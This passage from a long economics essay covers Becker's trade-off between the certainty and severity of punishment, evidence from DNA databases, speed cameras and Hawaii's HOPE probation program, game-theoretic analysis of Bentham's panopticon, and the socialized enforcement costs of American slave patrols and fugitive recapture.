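The English figures have a similar problem. In 2021 the government set a target of having 25,000 people on tags by 2025, which it met. Prisons were running out of space, and the government has set aside up to £175 million to expand tagging further between 2026 and 2029. All of this could have increased tagging even if its price had stayed the same. Low prices probably made the target affordable, but measuring their effect would require comparing areas that had the same laws and pressure on prisons but where the price of tags fell at different times.

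## Certain or severe punishment when detection is cheap

Electronic tags make it cheaper to punish offenders the police have already caught, while speed cameras and DNA databases make it cheaper to catch them. They raise the detection probability, the chance that someone notices an offense and traces it to the person who committed it. A government that catches more offenders could give each of them a lighter penalty and still deter as much crime.

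### Becker's trade-off

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time another way. Someone who faces a fine f with probability p expects to lose p × f. A 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 and a 50 percent chance of losing 200 both give an expected loss of 100. In either case, a person who considers only the expected loss will break the law for a gain of 101 but not for 99.

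The two penalties cost the government different amounts, however. Becker writes the total loss to society as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

O is the number of offenses, and D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain. C is the cost of police and courts, which rises with p. The last term is the cost of punishment, and b depends on the type of punishment. For fines b is about zero, because the money only changes hands. For prison b is more than one, because the cost includes both what the prisoner suffers and what taxpayers pay for guards.

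Suppose the government halves the probability of punishment, p, and doubles its severity, f. The expected penalty stays the same, so people commit as many offenses as before. Punishment also costs the same, even in the case of prison, because half as many people serve sentences twice as long. But the government spends less on police and courts. It can repeat this step until it catches very few offenders and punishes them extremely harshly. Becker thinks this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

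Cheaper detection doesn't change this conclusion by itself, since a government can still save money by catching fewer people as long as catching them costs something. If detection and conviction were free, the government could catch everyone, and Becker shows that a fine equal to the harm would then be enough. A driver whose speeding does 50 worth of harm on average would pay 50 every time, instead of 5,000 one time in a hundred.

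### Why certainty may deter more

The case for rare, harsh penalties assumes that offenders care only about the average loss. Becker points out that someone who dislikes risk would fear a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 more than a 50 percent chance of losing 200, which strengthens the case for harsh penalties. Someone who enjoys risk would fear the 50 percent chance more. The studies he cites usually found that crime responded more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, so he concluded that offenders on the whole like risk.

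Impatience would produce the same pattern. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, argue that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond more to a mild penalty that is immediate and probable than to a severe one that is delayed and unlikely. An impatient person hardly considers the tenth year of a prison sentence, but taxpayers still have to pay for it.

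Suppose, then, that a sentence four times as long deters only twice as much, so deterrence is p√f, where p is the chance of punishment and f is the sentence in days. A 10 percent chance of 100 days now deters as much as a 50 percent chance of 4 days. Let a day in prison cost the government 100, and let k be the cost per offense of raising p from zero to one. To keep p√f at 1, the sentence must be 1/p² days, so the government spends an average of kp on detection and 100/p on prison per offense. The total is lowest when p = 10/√k. The table applies this rule to three invented values of k.

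| Cost of each percentage point of detection | Best detection probability | Best sentence | Detection spending | Prison spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 20% | 25 days | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 50% | 4 days | 200 | 200 |

All costs are per offense. As detection becomes cheaper, the best sentence falls from 100 days to 4, and the average prison time per offense falls from 10 days to 2. Durlauf and Nagin similarly compare detection and prison costs, but they hold the expected sentence constant rather than deterrence. Becker also lets the number of offenses change, and finds that better police technology lowers the best penalty but may raise or lower the best detection probability, because a government that can deal with each case cheaply may tolerate more offenses.

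Very harsh penalties have other drawbacks. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, a kidnapper risks no extra punishment by killing his victim, who might otherwise identify him. To discourage the worse of two crimes, which economists call marginal deterrence, the law must punish the lesser crime less severely. Becker adds that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high.

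Punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence more when detection is poor. If the authorities punish offenders with probability p and innocent people with probability e, obeying the law reduces a person's expected fine by only (p − e)f, where f is the size of the fine. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, a 1 percent chance of a 10,000 fine loses half its deterrent effect, while a 50 percent chance of a 200 fine loses only 1 percent. But a camera that checks every car will wrongly accuse more drivers than an officer who stops a few, unless it makes far fewer mistakes per car.

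### DNA databases

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarizes for policymakers an influential 2013 review of deterrence research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin refines the old idea that certain punishment works better than severe punishment. He argues that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment that follows. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, also ranks likelihood first, then speed, then severity, but notes that the perceived risk of punishment doesn't always affect behavior.

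DNA databases offer a good test because they make it easier to catch a known offender without changing his sentence. By 1999 every American state had one, and states kept expanding them to cover new categories of offender. Doleac (2016), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, used records from seven states to compare people released just before these expansions with people released just after. Having to give a sample reduced the share of serious violent offenders with a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17 percent. For serious property offenders, the share fell by 2.4 points, though this result could more easily be due to chance. Since the databases also help convict people who do reoffend, offending probably fell by more than convictions did.

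Adding someone to an existing database cost less than $40. Doleac calculates that preventing one serious offense this way cost under $600, compared with about $7,600 through longer sentences and $26,300 to $62,500 through hiring police. Without the databases, longer sentences would have been cheaper than more police, which fits Becker's explanation of why governments rely on severe punishment when catching people takes a lot of labor. The database figure is rough. Doleac estimates that the databases' growth reduced violent crime by 7 to 45 percent between 2000 and 2010, and her cost estimates exclude the loss of privacy.

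A more precise estimate comes from a Danish reform that raised the share of people charged with crimes who were added to the DNA database from 4 percent in May 2005 to almost 40 percent that October. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged before and after the reform and estimated that registration reduced reoffending in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent. The effect lasted at least three years, though it was not clear for older offenders.

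Anker and colleagues also separated deterrence from detection. Processing a DNA sample takes weeks, so charges that the police filed soon after a crime couldn't have come from a database match. A fall in these quick charges reflects fewer crimes, while changes in slower charges also reflect better detection. They found that registration helped the police identify the offender in an extra 3 to 4 percent of crimes, and that a 1 percent rise in the probability of detection reduced crime by 2.7 percent.

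At that rate, better detection also means fewer punishments. The number of offenses that lead to punishment is p × O, so if p rises by 1 percent and O falls by 2.7 percent, the number of punishments falls by about 1.7 percent. If O fell by less than 1 percent, punishments would increase. The Danish estimate comes from people already charged with a crime, and others may respond less.

### Speed cameras

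Speed cameras also deter, but they punish far more people. Tang (2017), in *Do speed cameras save lives*, studied accidents at 2,500 camera sites in Britain. Within 500 meters of a camera, accidents fell by 17 to 39 percent and deaths by 58 to 68 percent, according to LSE's *Speed cameras reduce road accidents and traffic deaths according to new study* (2017). If officials put cameras where accidents had recently been unusually frequent, some of this fall would have happened anyway. The effects faded with distance, probably because drivers slowed down only where they expected a camera. Drivers who didn't know where the cameras were would have had to slow down everywhere to avoid punishment.

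New York City installed 2,000 speed cameras at different times between 2014 and 2023, so researchers could compare places that had them with places that didn't yet. *Can speed cameras make streets safer* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) made this comparison and found that the cameras reduced collisions and injuries. A separate study of the program's expansion from 2019 to 2021 found that crashes fell 14 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025). The city's cameras are limited to school zones (Rutgers School of Criminal Justice, *Study*), so cameras on other roads may have different effects.

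Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues' data include 18 million tickets. Police officers could hardly have stopped that many drivers. Each penalty may be light, but far more people receive one, which is another example of the scale effect.

### Short jail terms in Hawaii and elsewhere

In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, began HOPE, a program for people on probation, most of whom had drug problems. Until then, probationers could often miss appointments or fail drug tests several times without consequences, and then go to prison for months or years. Under HOPE they took frequent random drug tests, and every violation led to a short stay in jail, usually a few days. Someone who failed a test in the morning might be in court within hours, according to Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE*.

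Hawken and Kleiman randomly assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Within a year, police had rearrested 21 percent of the HOPE group and 47 percent of the control group. HOPE participants failed 13 percent of their drug tests, compared with 46 percent in the control group. Courts sentenced them to an average of 138 days behind bars, compared with 267 for the control group. Judges at first imposed jail terms of different lengths, but their sentences became more alike when they learned that longer terms didn't reduce later violations.

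HOPE spread to 28 states, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, but a larger trial didn't reproduce the fall in arrests. Researchers randomly assigned 1,504 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie, Zajac and colleagues, 2016) reported largely similar arrests in the two groups, apart from a drop in drug-related arrests at one site. Probationers under HOPE had more recorded violations, as we would expect from closer checking. The full report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), found that HOPE also cost more than ordinary probation over six months.

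Poor implementation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 2016 article rated implementation very good to excellent, although not every site ensured quick hearings, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates the program ineffective. In *Still HOPEful*, Humphreys and Kilmer (2020) object that the main article left out drug use, which the researchers had planned to measure and which fell significantly. But only 149 people took the drug test behind this finding.

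One possible explanation is that HOPE made punishment certain for drug use and missed appointments but did nothing to help the police solve burglaries. Drug use could then fall without other crime changing. In Hawaii, other crime may have fallen because the participants' drug use caused more of it. If so, certain punishment deters the behavior that the authorities can check, and how much else changes depends on the people involved.

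### Have penalties become lighter?

Becker suggests that better police technology may explain why punishments became milder over the long run. Both changed over the same period, but so did wealth and ideas about cruelty, and he offers no test to separate their effects.

Becker's figures for different crimes show that punishment can be both more certain and more severe. In the United States in 1960, courts found someone guilty in about 58 percent of known murders, and state prisoners served about ten years before their first release. For burglary the figures were 13 percent and two years. Becker acknowledges that these percentages contain large errors, but the pattern fits his model's prediction that a government will spend more on both catching and punishing people whose crimes do more harm. Cheaper detection should lower the best penalty for a given crime, but lawmakers may raise the penalty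 if they also come to regard the crime as more harmful.

Recent American history doesn't support the hopeful view that better detection leads to milder penalties. States created and expanded their DNA databases from 1988 onward, and Doleac writes that for several decades the country focused on sending more people to prison for longer terms. Sentences might have grown even more without the databases, so better detection may still have had a moderating effect. England decided to release many prisoners earlier with electronic tags, but its prisons were running out of space, so this isn't a clear example of better detection leading to milder penalties either.

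Better detection can also make a penalty harsher in practice, even if lawmakers don't change it. Suppose they set a fine of 10,000 when the police catch 1 percent of offenders. If cameras raise that share to 50 percent and the fine stays the same, the expected penalty rises from 100 to 5,000. To restore the old level, lawmakers would have to cut the fine to 200, which opponents could portray as soft on crime.

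Becker's government has a reason to make this cut because it counts the offender's suffering as a loss. A ruler or employer who ignores that suffering would gain only what he saves on punishment, so he may prefer a harsh penalty even when he catches everyone. The mine owner in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, for example, buys more guns once monitoring is perfect, even though he never has to punish anyone.

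### The case against catching everyone

Near-perfect enforcement could be harmful even if every penalty were light. For example, planters who broke the Southern laws against enticement gave black sharecroppers a chance to move to a better job. If officials had detected every offer, even a modest fine might have ended the offers. Full enforcement of a bad law removes the benefits of breaking it, and people may never see what would happen without the law.

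Cheap detection can also remove discretion. A police officer can let a driver go if he is rushing someone to hospital, and a jury can refuse to convict under a law it considers unjust. A camera that issues fines automatically allows for neither, unless somebody reviews the fines. In Becker's framework, a fine equal to the harm partly solves this problem, because the driver can speed and pay when the trip is important enough. But that works only if lawmakers set the fine correctly, and it doesn't help someone too poor to pay. Light penalties may also help a bad law survive, since people are less likely to go to court or protest over a small fine.

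The main reply is that partial enforcement is often unfair. When the police can stop only a few of the people who break a law, they choose whom to stop, and those who get away with breaking bad laws may mostly be people the police like. Cities can use cameras to fine drivers without a police stop, and Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues say that many adopted them to make roads safer without expanding police contact. Doleac argues that DNA databases could reduce racial bias, because a match doesn't depend on an officer's or witness's view of the suspect.

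Automated detection can still be selective, though. Officials choose which streets get cameras, and a DNA database makes it easier to catch people who are already in it. If the police used to arrest members of one group more often than others for the same behavior, members of that group will be easier to catch in future. A universal database would remove this imbalance, and Doleac quotes Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, as saying that it would also reduce wrongful convictions. But it would let the state identify every citizen.

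Courts can keep discretion over punishment even when detection is fair. A city could record every speeding car and still let a judge cancel the fine of a driver on his way to hospital. The harder cases are laws that the people they harm can't change. New York drivers who dislike the cameras can vote against the politicians who support them, but by the early twentieth century most black sharecroppers in the South couldn't vote. Fining every planter who offered them work would have treated the planters equally and left the sharecroppers worse off.

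## The panopticon: replacing guards with uncertainty

In the 1780s the brothers Samuel and Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, or inspection house, a building that would deter people even when nobody was watching them. An inspector at the center could see into every room, but nobody in the rooms could see him, so they would have to behave as if he might be watching. Its appeal was partly financial, since one hidden inspector might do the work of many visible guards.

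### Samuel's workshop

Samuel, a naval engineer, managed workshops and shipbuilding at Krichev, in what is now Belarus, on an estate belonging to Prince Grigory Potemkin, a favorite of Catherine the Great. The serfs there didn't know the trades he needed, so he recruited about twenty skilled workers from England to train and supervise them. Werrett (1999), in *Potemkin and the Panopticon*, argues that Samuel designed the inspection house in 1786 because of problems with these English supervisors, not to oversee the serfs, as historians have usually assumed. Samuel was told in a report that September that the supervisors were lazy, stole, quarreled and drank, while the serfs gave him no particular trouble. Stanziani (2009), in *The Traveling Panopticon*, also traces the idea to the difficulty of controlling the English workers. If they are right, Samuel invented the panopticon mainly to watch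 the supervisors.

Samuel Bentham never built the panopticon at Krichev, because Potemkin sold the estate in 1787. Twenty years later he built a naval training school in St. Petersburg on the same principle, though it burned down in 1818. *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon* (Steadman, 2012) reports that the school's inspector sat in a chair on ropes and could hoist himself through the middle of the building to arrive unexpectedly on any floor.

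### Jeremy's prison

Jeremy Bentham, who was staying at Krichev when his brother drew up the plan, saw wider uses for it. In his *Panopticon* letters, published in 1791, he wrote that ideally an inspector would watch every person at every moment. Since this was impossible, each person should have reason to think he was being watched and no way of finding out otherwise.

The prison in the letters is a ring of cells around a central lodge. Each cell has a window in the outer wall, which lights the prisoner from behind, and an open grating on the inner side. Blinds cover the lodge's windows, and partitions inside it stop light from shining through and revealing whether anyone is there. At night, lamps with reflectors light the cells. A tin tube from each cell to the lodge lets the inspector talk to one prisoner without the others learning that he is busy. A building 100 feet across would have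 48 cells on each floor, and one inspector could see two floors, or 96 cells, from the same room.

Bentham recommended the plan for workhouses, hospitals, factories and schools as well. He thought it would help most in factories that paid by the hour, because workers paid by the piece already had a reason to work. He raised the objection that constant inspection in schools might produce "a set of machines under the similitude of men", but replied that he wouldn't mind as long as they were happy.

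### The contractor's profit

Bentham wanted to hand the prison to a private contractor, who would keep the profits for life unless someone proved misconduct. The contractor could choose the prisoners' trades but couldn't starve them, and Bentham was inclined to ban beatings too. A prisoner who refused to work would sit alone all day with bad bread and water. If he worked, he would earn money in proportion to what he produced and could buy meat and beer from the contractor, who set the prices.

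Bentham said openly that the contractor could "fleece" prisoners twice, by paying them less than the going rate and by overcharging them for what they bought. The mine owner in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model also cuts wages by making it worse for workers to refuse, but he has to pay for his own guns. Bentham's plan is a case of socialized enforcement, because the state would supply the captive workers and he expected it to cover some of the contractor's losses.

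Bentham also expected the building to save money. He thought that thin walls would be enough if nobody could start digging unseen, and that prisoners wouldn't need irons. He contrasted his contractor's small staff with the "pyramid of under-keepers" in an earlier government plan for a prison with 888 inmates. He also expected the inspector's family, who would live with him in the lodge and have little else to look at, to watch the prisoners without pay.

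To protect the prisoners, Bentham proposed a kind of insurance. If about 15 out of 300 prisoners were expected to die each year, the state would give the contractor £150 and take back £10 for every prisoner who died or escaped. A contractor who lost only ten would keep £50. The contractor would also have to publish his accounts under oath.

### How many cells can one inspector hold?

Suppose a prisoner gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 100 if the inspector sees him. He obeys if the expected punishment exceeds the gain, which requires more than a 10 percent chance of being seen.

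If prisoners can see which cell the inspector is looking into, he deters only the prisoner he is watching. If he is hidden, each prisoner in a building with n cells faces a 1/n chance of being watched. With nine cells the chance is 11 percent and everyone obeys, so one hidden inspector can deter as many prisoners as nine visible ones. A tenth cell lowers the chance to exactly 10 percent, at which a prisoner is indifferent between obeying and breaking the rule.

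More generally, if G is the gain from disobedience, F is the penalty and m is the number of cells the inspector can take in at once, he can hold

n < mF/G.

Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lets the inspector control 99 cells instead of nine. Watching ten cells at once instead of one has the same effect, so he could just control Bentham's 96 cells with a penalty of 100. Bentham thought an inspector could see half the ring without changing posture, but an inspector who can see 48 people won't necessarily notice what each of them is doing. If the inspector is away from the lodge half the time, the detection probability halves and the limit falls from nine cells to four.

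Offenses that take longer are easier to deter. If an inspector looks into one random cell each minute in a 96-cell building, a prisoner who breaks a rule for one minute has about a 1 percent chance of being caught. If the offense takes half an hour, the chance rises to 27 percent. The design should therefore prevent prisoners from digging tunnels much better than it prevents them from whispering.

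### An inspector who would rather not look

The calculation assumes that the inspector keeps looking even if everyone obeys. But then he never finds anything and may be tempted to stop. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game.

A check costs the inspector k. He loses L, which is larger than k, when he misses disobedience, and nothing when he catches it. If he always checked, the prisoner would always obey and the checks would be a waste. If he never checked, the prisoner would always disobey and a check would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore checks with probability p and the prisoner disobeys with probability q, both strictly between 0 and 1.

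The prisoner is willing to vary his behavior only if obeying and disobeying are equally good for him, so G = pF, or p = G/F. The inspector is willing to vary his only if a check costs as much as it saves on average, so k = qL, or

q = k/L.

The table uses a gain of 10 and an L of 20.

| Case | How often the inspector checks | How often the prisoner disobeys | Inspector's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
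| Check costs 1, penalty 100 | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| Check costs 0.5, penalty 100 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Check costs 1, penalty 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 1 |
| Check costs 1, penalty 100, inspector bound to check | just over 10% | 0% | just over 0.1 |

Halving the cost of a check halves disobedience but doesn't make the inspector check more often. If checks became cheaper because each took half as much of a guard's time, the prison could make the same number of checks with half the guards. The mine owner, by contrast, buys more guns when they become cheaper.

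A harsher penalty, on the other hand, doesn't reduce disobedience, because the inspector responds by checking less. It deters more only if something prevents him from doing so. An inspector who could commit to checking slightly more than 10 percent of the time would also cut his average cost by about nine tenths, because he would no longer have any losses from disobedience.

Several parts of Bentham's plan deal with this problem. The contractor lives in the lodge, so checking on the prisoners takes little effort, and his family may look out at the cells when they are bored. He loses money when prisoners are idle and pays £10 when one escapes, and both raise L. But his contract gives him little reason to look for misconduct that costs him nothing, such as a keeper insulting prisoners who go on working.

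The game also assumes that prisoners know how often the inspector checks, and that they use this to calculate whether breaking the rules is worth the risk. Some people don't make this calculation. In the telemarketing experiment, for example, many callers didn't cheat more when the company checked less.

### What prisoners can find out

Bentham expected prisoners to test the inspector with small offenses, then larger ones if nothing happened, and so learn the difference between "a loose inspection and a strict one". He therefore wanted each prisoner to be actually watched for as much of the time as possible. An empty inspector's lodge might work for a while, but he didn't intend to rely on it.

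Suppose the lodge is empty and a prisoner starts out believing that each offense carries a 10 percent chance of punishment. If that were true, he would have less than a 10 percent chance of getting away with 22 offenses in a row, so if he does, he should suspect that the risk is lower than he thought. If prisoners can talk to each other, 22 of them can run the same test by breaking one rule each. The building therefore has to keep prisoners apart as well as hide the inspector. Bentham's first plan put each prisoner in a cell alone. In the revised plan of 1791, three or four shared a cell, and Steadman points out that they could also have shouted or signaled to a dozen neighboring cells.

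Uncertainty about detection also deters people only if somebody can carry out the punishment. In the 1791 plan, a guard who spotted trouble would have had to leave his hidden gallery, run to a staircase and cross a bridge to the cells in full view of the prisoners. They would have had time to stop, and would have known that he wasn't watching anyone else.

Joint disobedience makes punishment less likely for each prisoner, because the inspector can't watch while he is punishing someone. Suppose one inspector holds nine prisoners and each punishment takes as long as ten looks. If only one prisoner misbehaves, the inspector has an 11 percent chance of catching him. If all nine misbehave continually, the inspector catches one immediately but then spends most of his time on punishment. The chance that a given offense is punished falls to roughly 1 percent, so each prisoner gains by continuing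 to misbehave. With the same inspector, the prisoners could all obey or all misbehave, depending on what they expect the others to do.

### Who inspects the inspector?

Bentham claimed that the panopticon solved the problem of who guards the guards. The head keeper could watch his subordinates from the lodge as easily as he watched the prisoners, and a prisoner could complain to him directly through the tube. Magistrates could inspect the whole prison in minutes, whereas in an ordinary jail they might have to go from cell to cell, which gave the staff time to hide abuses. Members of the public could visit too, and would act as witnesses against the contractor if he neglected his duties.

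This would probably have made abuse harder to hide, but only if people kept visiting. Magistrates who find nothing wrong have the same reason as the inspector to stop checking. The 1791 plan also made the staff harder to supervise, because its galleries and chapel blocked the view across the building and no senior officer could see all the guards at once.

### The prisons that governments built

Bentham spent about twenty years and a good deal of his own money trying to build a panopticon in England before he gave up. By Steadman's count, governments elsewhere have built barely a dozen true panopticons. Three are domed prisons built in the Netherlands in the late nineteenth century. Illinois planned eight round cellhouses for its Stateville prison, begun in 1916, but finished only four. It soon demolished three as unusable and replaced them with long, straight blocks.

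Stateville had a glass guard post in the middle of each cellhouse, and a former inmate told an interviewer that prisoners "know all the time where the screw is". The guard therefore resembled the visible inspector in the example above, who controls only the person he is looking at. Hiding the inspector was harder than Bentham had expected. The open cell fronts that let a guard see in also let the prisoners see out. In the first design, the screens meant to conceal the inspector would have left the lodge almost completely dark.

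Radial prisons were far more successful. By the middle of the twentieth century there were about 300, including Pentonville in London, which opened in 1842. They have straight wings that meet at a central hall, and solid cell doors with peepholes. Prisoners can't see a guard coming, so they have to assume he might look in at any moment. Officers in the central hall can't see into the cells, but they can watch the guards. Steadman concludes that this layout achieved the one-way view Bentham wanted. It also addressed a problem similar to Samuel's original one at Krichev, since it kept the supervisors, rather than the prisoners, under constant observation.

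The failure of the round prisons is therefore evidence more against Bentham's building than against using uncertainty to replace guards. But radial prisons relied on peepholes, which work only if a guard walks up to them, so they lost much of the labor savings that the panopticon was supposed to provide. Blamires compares Bentham's design to a steam engine that lets one person do the work of many. It is unclear whether the design ever achieved this, because Steadman's comparison covers the layout of the buildings and not the number of guards per prisoner.

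### Foucault and his critics

The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon famous in 1975 by treating it as a model of modern society. He argued that power works best when it is visible but impossible to verify. The prisoner can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone is watching, so he begins to police himself, and it hardly matters who is inside. Foucault thought that schools, hospitals and asylums controlled people in much the same way. He contrasted this with older monarchies, which displayed their power through public executions.

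Foucault's claim goes further than the arithmetic. A prisoner who only calculates will misbehave once he is sure the lodge is empty, but Foucault's prisoner has absorbed the discipline and will still behave. Stateville's inmates apparently kept track of the guard, which fits calculation better, though the guard was too easy to see for Stateville to be a fair test of Foucault's theory.

Historians have objected to Foucault's account. Janet Semple, who wrote a history of Bentham's prison project, thinks Foucault was unfair to a kindly reformer who also wanted government offices to be open to inspection. Werrett adds that Samuel designed the panopticon for a nobleman's estate in absolutist Russia, which seems to conflict with Foucault's view that the old and new forms of power are incompatible. Safaei (2020) complains that Foucault's influence has left Bentham best known for an idea that takes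 up only eighteen pages of *The Rationale of Punishment*, one of his main works on the subject. There were also few panopticons, so the building is a poor guide to how nineteenth-century prisons worked. Foucault could reply that he was describing a principle rather than a type of building. Prisoners at Pentonville did live with uncertain inspection, but they were also kept behind locked doors, with guards patrolling outside.

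## Overseers, slave patrols and fugitive recapture in American slavery

Most enslaved people in the American South worked in open fields, not behind locked doors like the prisoners at Pentonville, and their owners relied on other people to stop them from escaping. Owners paid for some of this enforcement, but much of the cost fell on neighbors who owned no slaves and on the federal government, which also taxed the free states. The economic historian Jeffrey Rogers Hummel and others argue that slavery depended on this socialized enforcement.

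| Where | Who did the enforcing | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| On the plantation | Overseers and enslaved drivers | The owner |
| On county roads | Slave patrols | White men drafted to serve |
| In the free states, privately | Slave catchers and people seeking rewards | The owner |
| In the free states, officially | Federal officers and citizens they called on | Mostly the public |

### Overseers and drivers

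An overseer was usually a white employee who ran the fields for the owner. Enslaved drivers worked under him and set the pace of the gangs. The owner paid the overseer a salary and gave up the field work that the drivers could otherwise have done.

Hummel's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* gives figures for a rough estimate of what an owner lost by using a field hand as a driver. In the mid-1850s, prime field hands sold for upwards of $1,200, and owners earned an average of 8 to 10 percent a year on their slaves. A prime hand therefore brought in about $96 to $120 a year after the cost of feeding and managing him. An owner who took him out of the field lost at least that much, since the hand still had to be fed.

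Nearly three quarters of enslaved people worked in plantation agriculture, where close supervision paid best. Hummel cites Fogel and Engerman's estimate that slave gangs did as much in about 35 minutes as a free farmer did in an hour. In towns, where more jobs needed skill and initiative, owners often hired people out and gave them a fixed sum or a share of the earnings. Some enslaved carpenters and masons chose their own employers and lived apart from their owners. These owners gave up some control because keeping it would have cost more than it brought in. Owners had less reason to economize on enforcement that somebody else paid for.

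### The patrols

County courts and state militias formed the patrols, according to Hadden's *Slave Patrols*, a history of Virginia and the Carolinas. Both "respectable" men and poor whites served. Patrollers enforced curfews, checked travelers' passes and broke up gatherings, according to the National Law Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund.

Hummel writes that most able-bodied white men in the South had to serve on slave patrols, and usually had to pay a fine or hire a substitute to be excused. A small farmer who owned no slaves could therefore spend his nights guarding other people's slaves. A statute reproduced in Learning for Justice's *Laws of North Carolina* limited service to six months in any two years and fined captains $10 for failing to appoint patrols. It also excused patrollers from jury service, most military duty and road work. These exemptions rewarded patrollers at little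 expense to slaveholders, because other residents had to mend the roads in their place. Patrollers in some other areas received money.

Hummel estimated that patrol duty cost $4.5 million a year, using the fines for not serving that were set in all but three of the slave states. Fines are a rough guide to what the patrollers' time was worth. A man who served when he could have paid may have valued his time at less than the fine, and he may even have liked the work. *Investigating Patrollers*, a review of Hadden's book in Commonplace, suggests that patrolling strengthened men's sense of community and honor. The fine overstates the burden for such men. But the estimate covers only patrols, and Hummel treats it as a minimum for the total waste caused by socialized enforcement.

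A count of guard labor based on occupations, like Bowles and Jayadev's, would miss most of these men, because the census listed a farmer who patrolled as a farmer.

### Could slaveholders have paid for their own guards?

Hummel's argument runs as follows:

1. Forcing people to work takes labor and other resources that free labor doesn't require.
2. Owners compare the cost of force with the cost of rewards, and use whichever is cheaper for a given job.
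3. The law made other people pay part of the cost of force.
4. Owners therefore used more force than they would have if they had paid for all of it, and they had no reason to object when enforcement cost more than it brought in.

The first three steps are well supported. The fourth is plausible because an owner who drove people harder gave them more reason to run, and his neighbors bore part of the cost of catching them. Comparing counties with heavier and lighter patrols would test the fourth step directly.

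Hummel's dissertation, *Deadweight loss and the American Civil War* (2001), goes further and claims that slavery needed extensive subsidies from every level of government to survive. One objection is that slavery was profitable enough to pay for its own guards, and Hummel's figures support this for patrols. He puts the value of all slaves in 1860 at between $2.7 billion and $3.7 billion. At a return of 8 to 10 percent, owners earned between $216 million and $370 million a year. Patrols cost about 1 to 2 percent of that, or a little over $1 for each of the nearly 4 million slaves. If slaveholders had paid the full cost, their average return would have fallen by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Even if patrols cost ten times as much, owners would have kept roughly four fifths of their income or more.

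Slaveholders would still have needed a government to organize the patrols, since each would have preferred to let his neighbors pay for them. A tax on slaves could have solved that problem within the South. But a tax in Mississippi could not make a Pennsylvania sheriff jail a fugitive, so the claim that slavery needed subsidies is stronger for the capture of people who had crossed into free states.

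### What an escape cost

The census recorded 1,011 fugitives in 1850, about 0.03 percent of all slaves, and 803 in 1860, about 0.02 percent. Many historians have concluded from these figures that escape hardly mattered economically. Hummel and Weingast (2006), in *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, object that these averages don't show who ran or from where. Between 70 and 80 percent of runaways were able-bodied men in their prime, whom owners valued most. Enslaved people in the border states also had a much shorter journey than those in South Carolina.

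To estimate what this risk did to prices, Hummel and Weingast use the formula

PVp = (1 − p) × PV0 × 0.10/(0.10 + p),

where PV0 is what a man would sell for if he could never escape, p is his chance of escaping for good in a given year, and 0.10 is the interest rate. The buyer may lose the man in the first year, which is why the price includes 1 − p. The risk recurs every year, so it reduces the value of future work in the same way as a higher interest rate. The table applies the formula to a man worth $1,200, using escape rates for prime-age men in 1850 from Hummel's two accounts.

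| State | Yearly chance of escape | Value to an owner who kept him there |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 5.68% | $722 |
| Maryland | 1.5% | $1,028 |
| Missouri | 0.34% | $1,157 |
| South Carolina | 0.02% | $1,197 |

These values probably exaggerate the loss, since the formula assumes that a man of fifty is as likely to run as a man of twenty-five. Market prices also couldn't fall as far as $722 if an owner in Delaware could sell the man to a planter farther south. Prices in Richmond were usually about 10 percent lower than in Charleston. Hummel and Weingast attribute that gap to escape risk, though others attribute such differences to better cotton land.

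Owners sold people south or moved there with them. Between 1830 and 1860, the enslaved share of the population fell from 23 to 13 percent in Maryland and from 18 to 10 percent in Missouri, while in the South as a whole it stayed at about a third. Allen and colleagues also found that across the whole country in 1860, free workers tended to live nearer the northern border and enslaved workers farther from it. Because distance substituted for guards, one person's escape could make an owner more likely to sell those who stayed.

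The census figures for runaways are too low. *Contested Property* (Dittmar and Naidu 2015) uses over 29,000 newspaper advertisements for runaways and finds that the owners who placed them usually weren't listed in the census as having runaways. It estimates that the true rate of flight was at least double the census rate and possibly ten times as high. The higher multiple can't apply everywhere, because more than half of Delaware's prime-age enslaved men would then have fled every year. It may also include people who later came back or were caught. The historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger put all runaways at over 50,000 a year, but most were gone for only a few weeks or months. Owners still lost their labor during that time and had to search for them.

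### Rewards and the decision to pursue

An owner whose slave had left the county could advertise a reward. The Conversation's *In a digital archive of fugitive slave ads* estimates that Southern newspapers may have printed as many as 200,000 such notices. It describes a public reward, which drew other white people into the search, as the method most likely to get a fugitive back. Owners paid these rewards themselves, and Dittmar and Naidu found that they offered relatively high ones in the border states, where a fugitive had the best chance of escaping.

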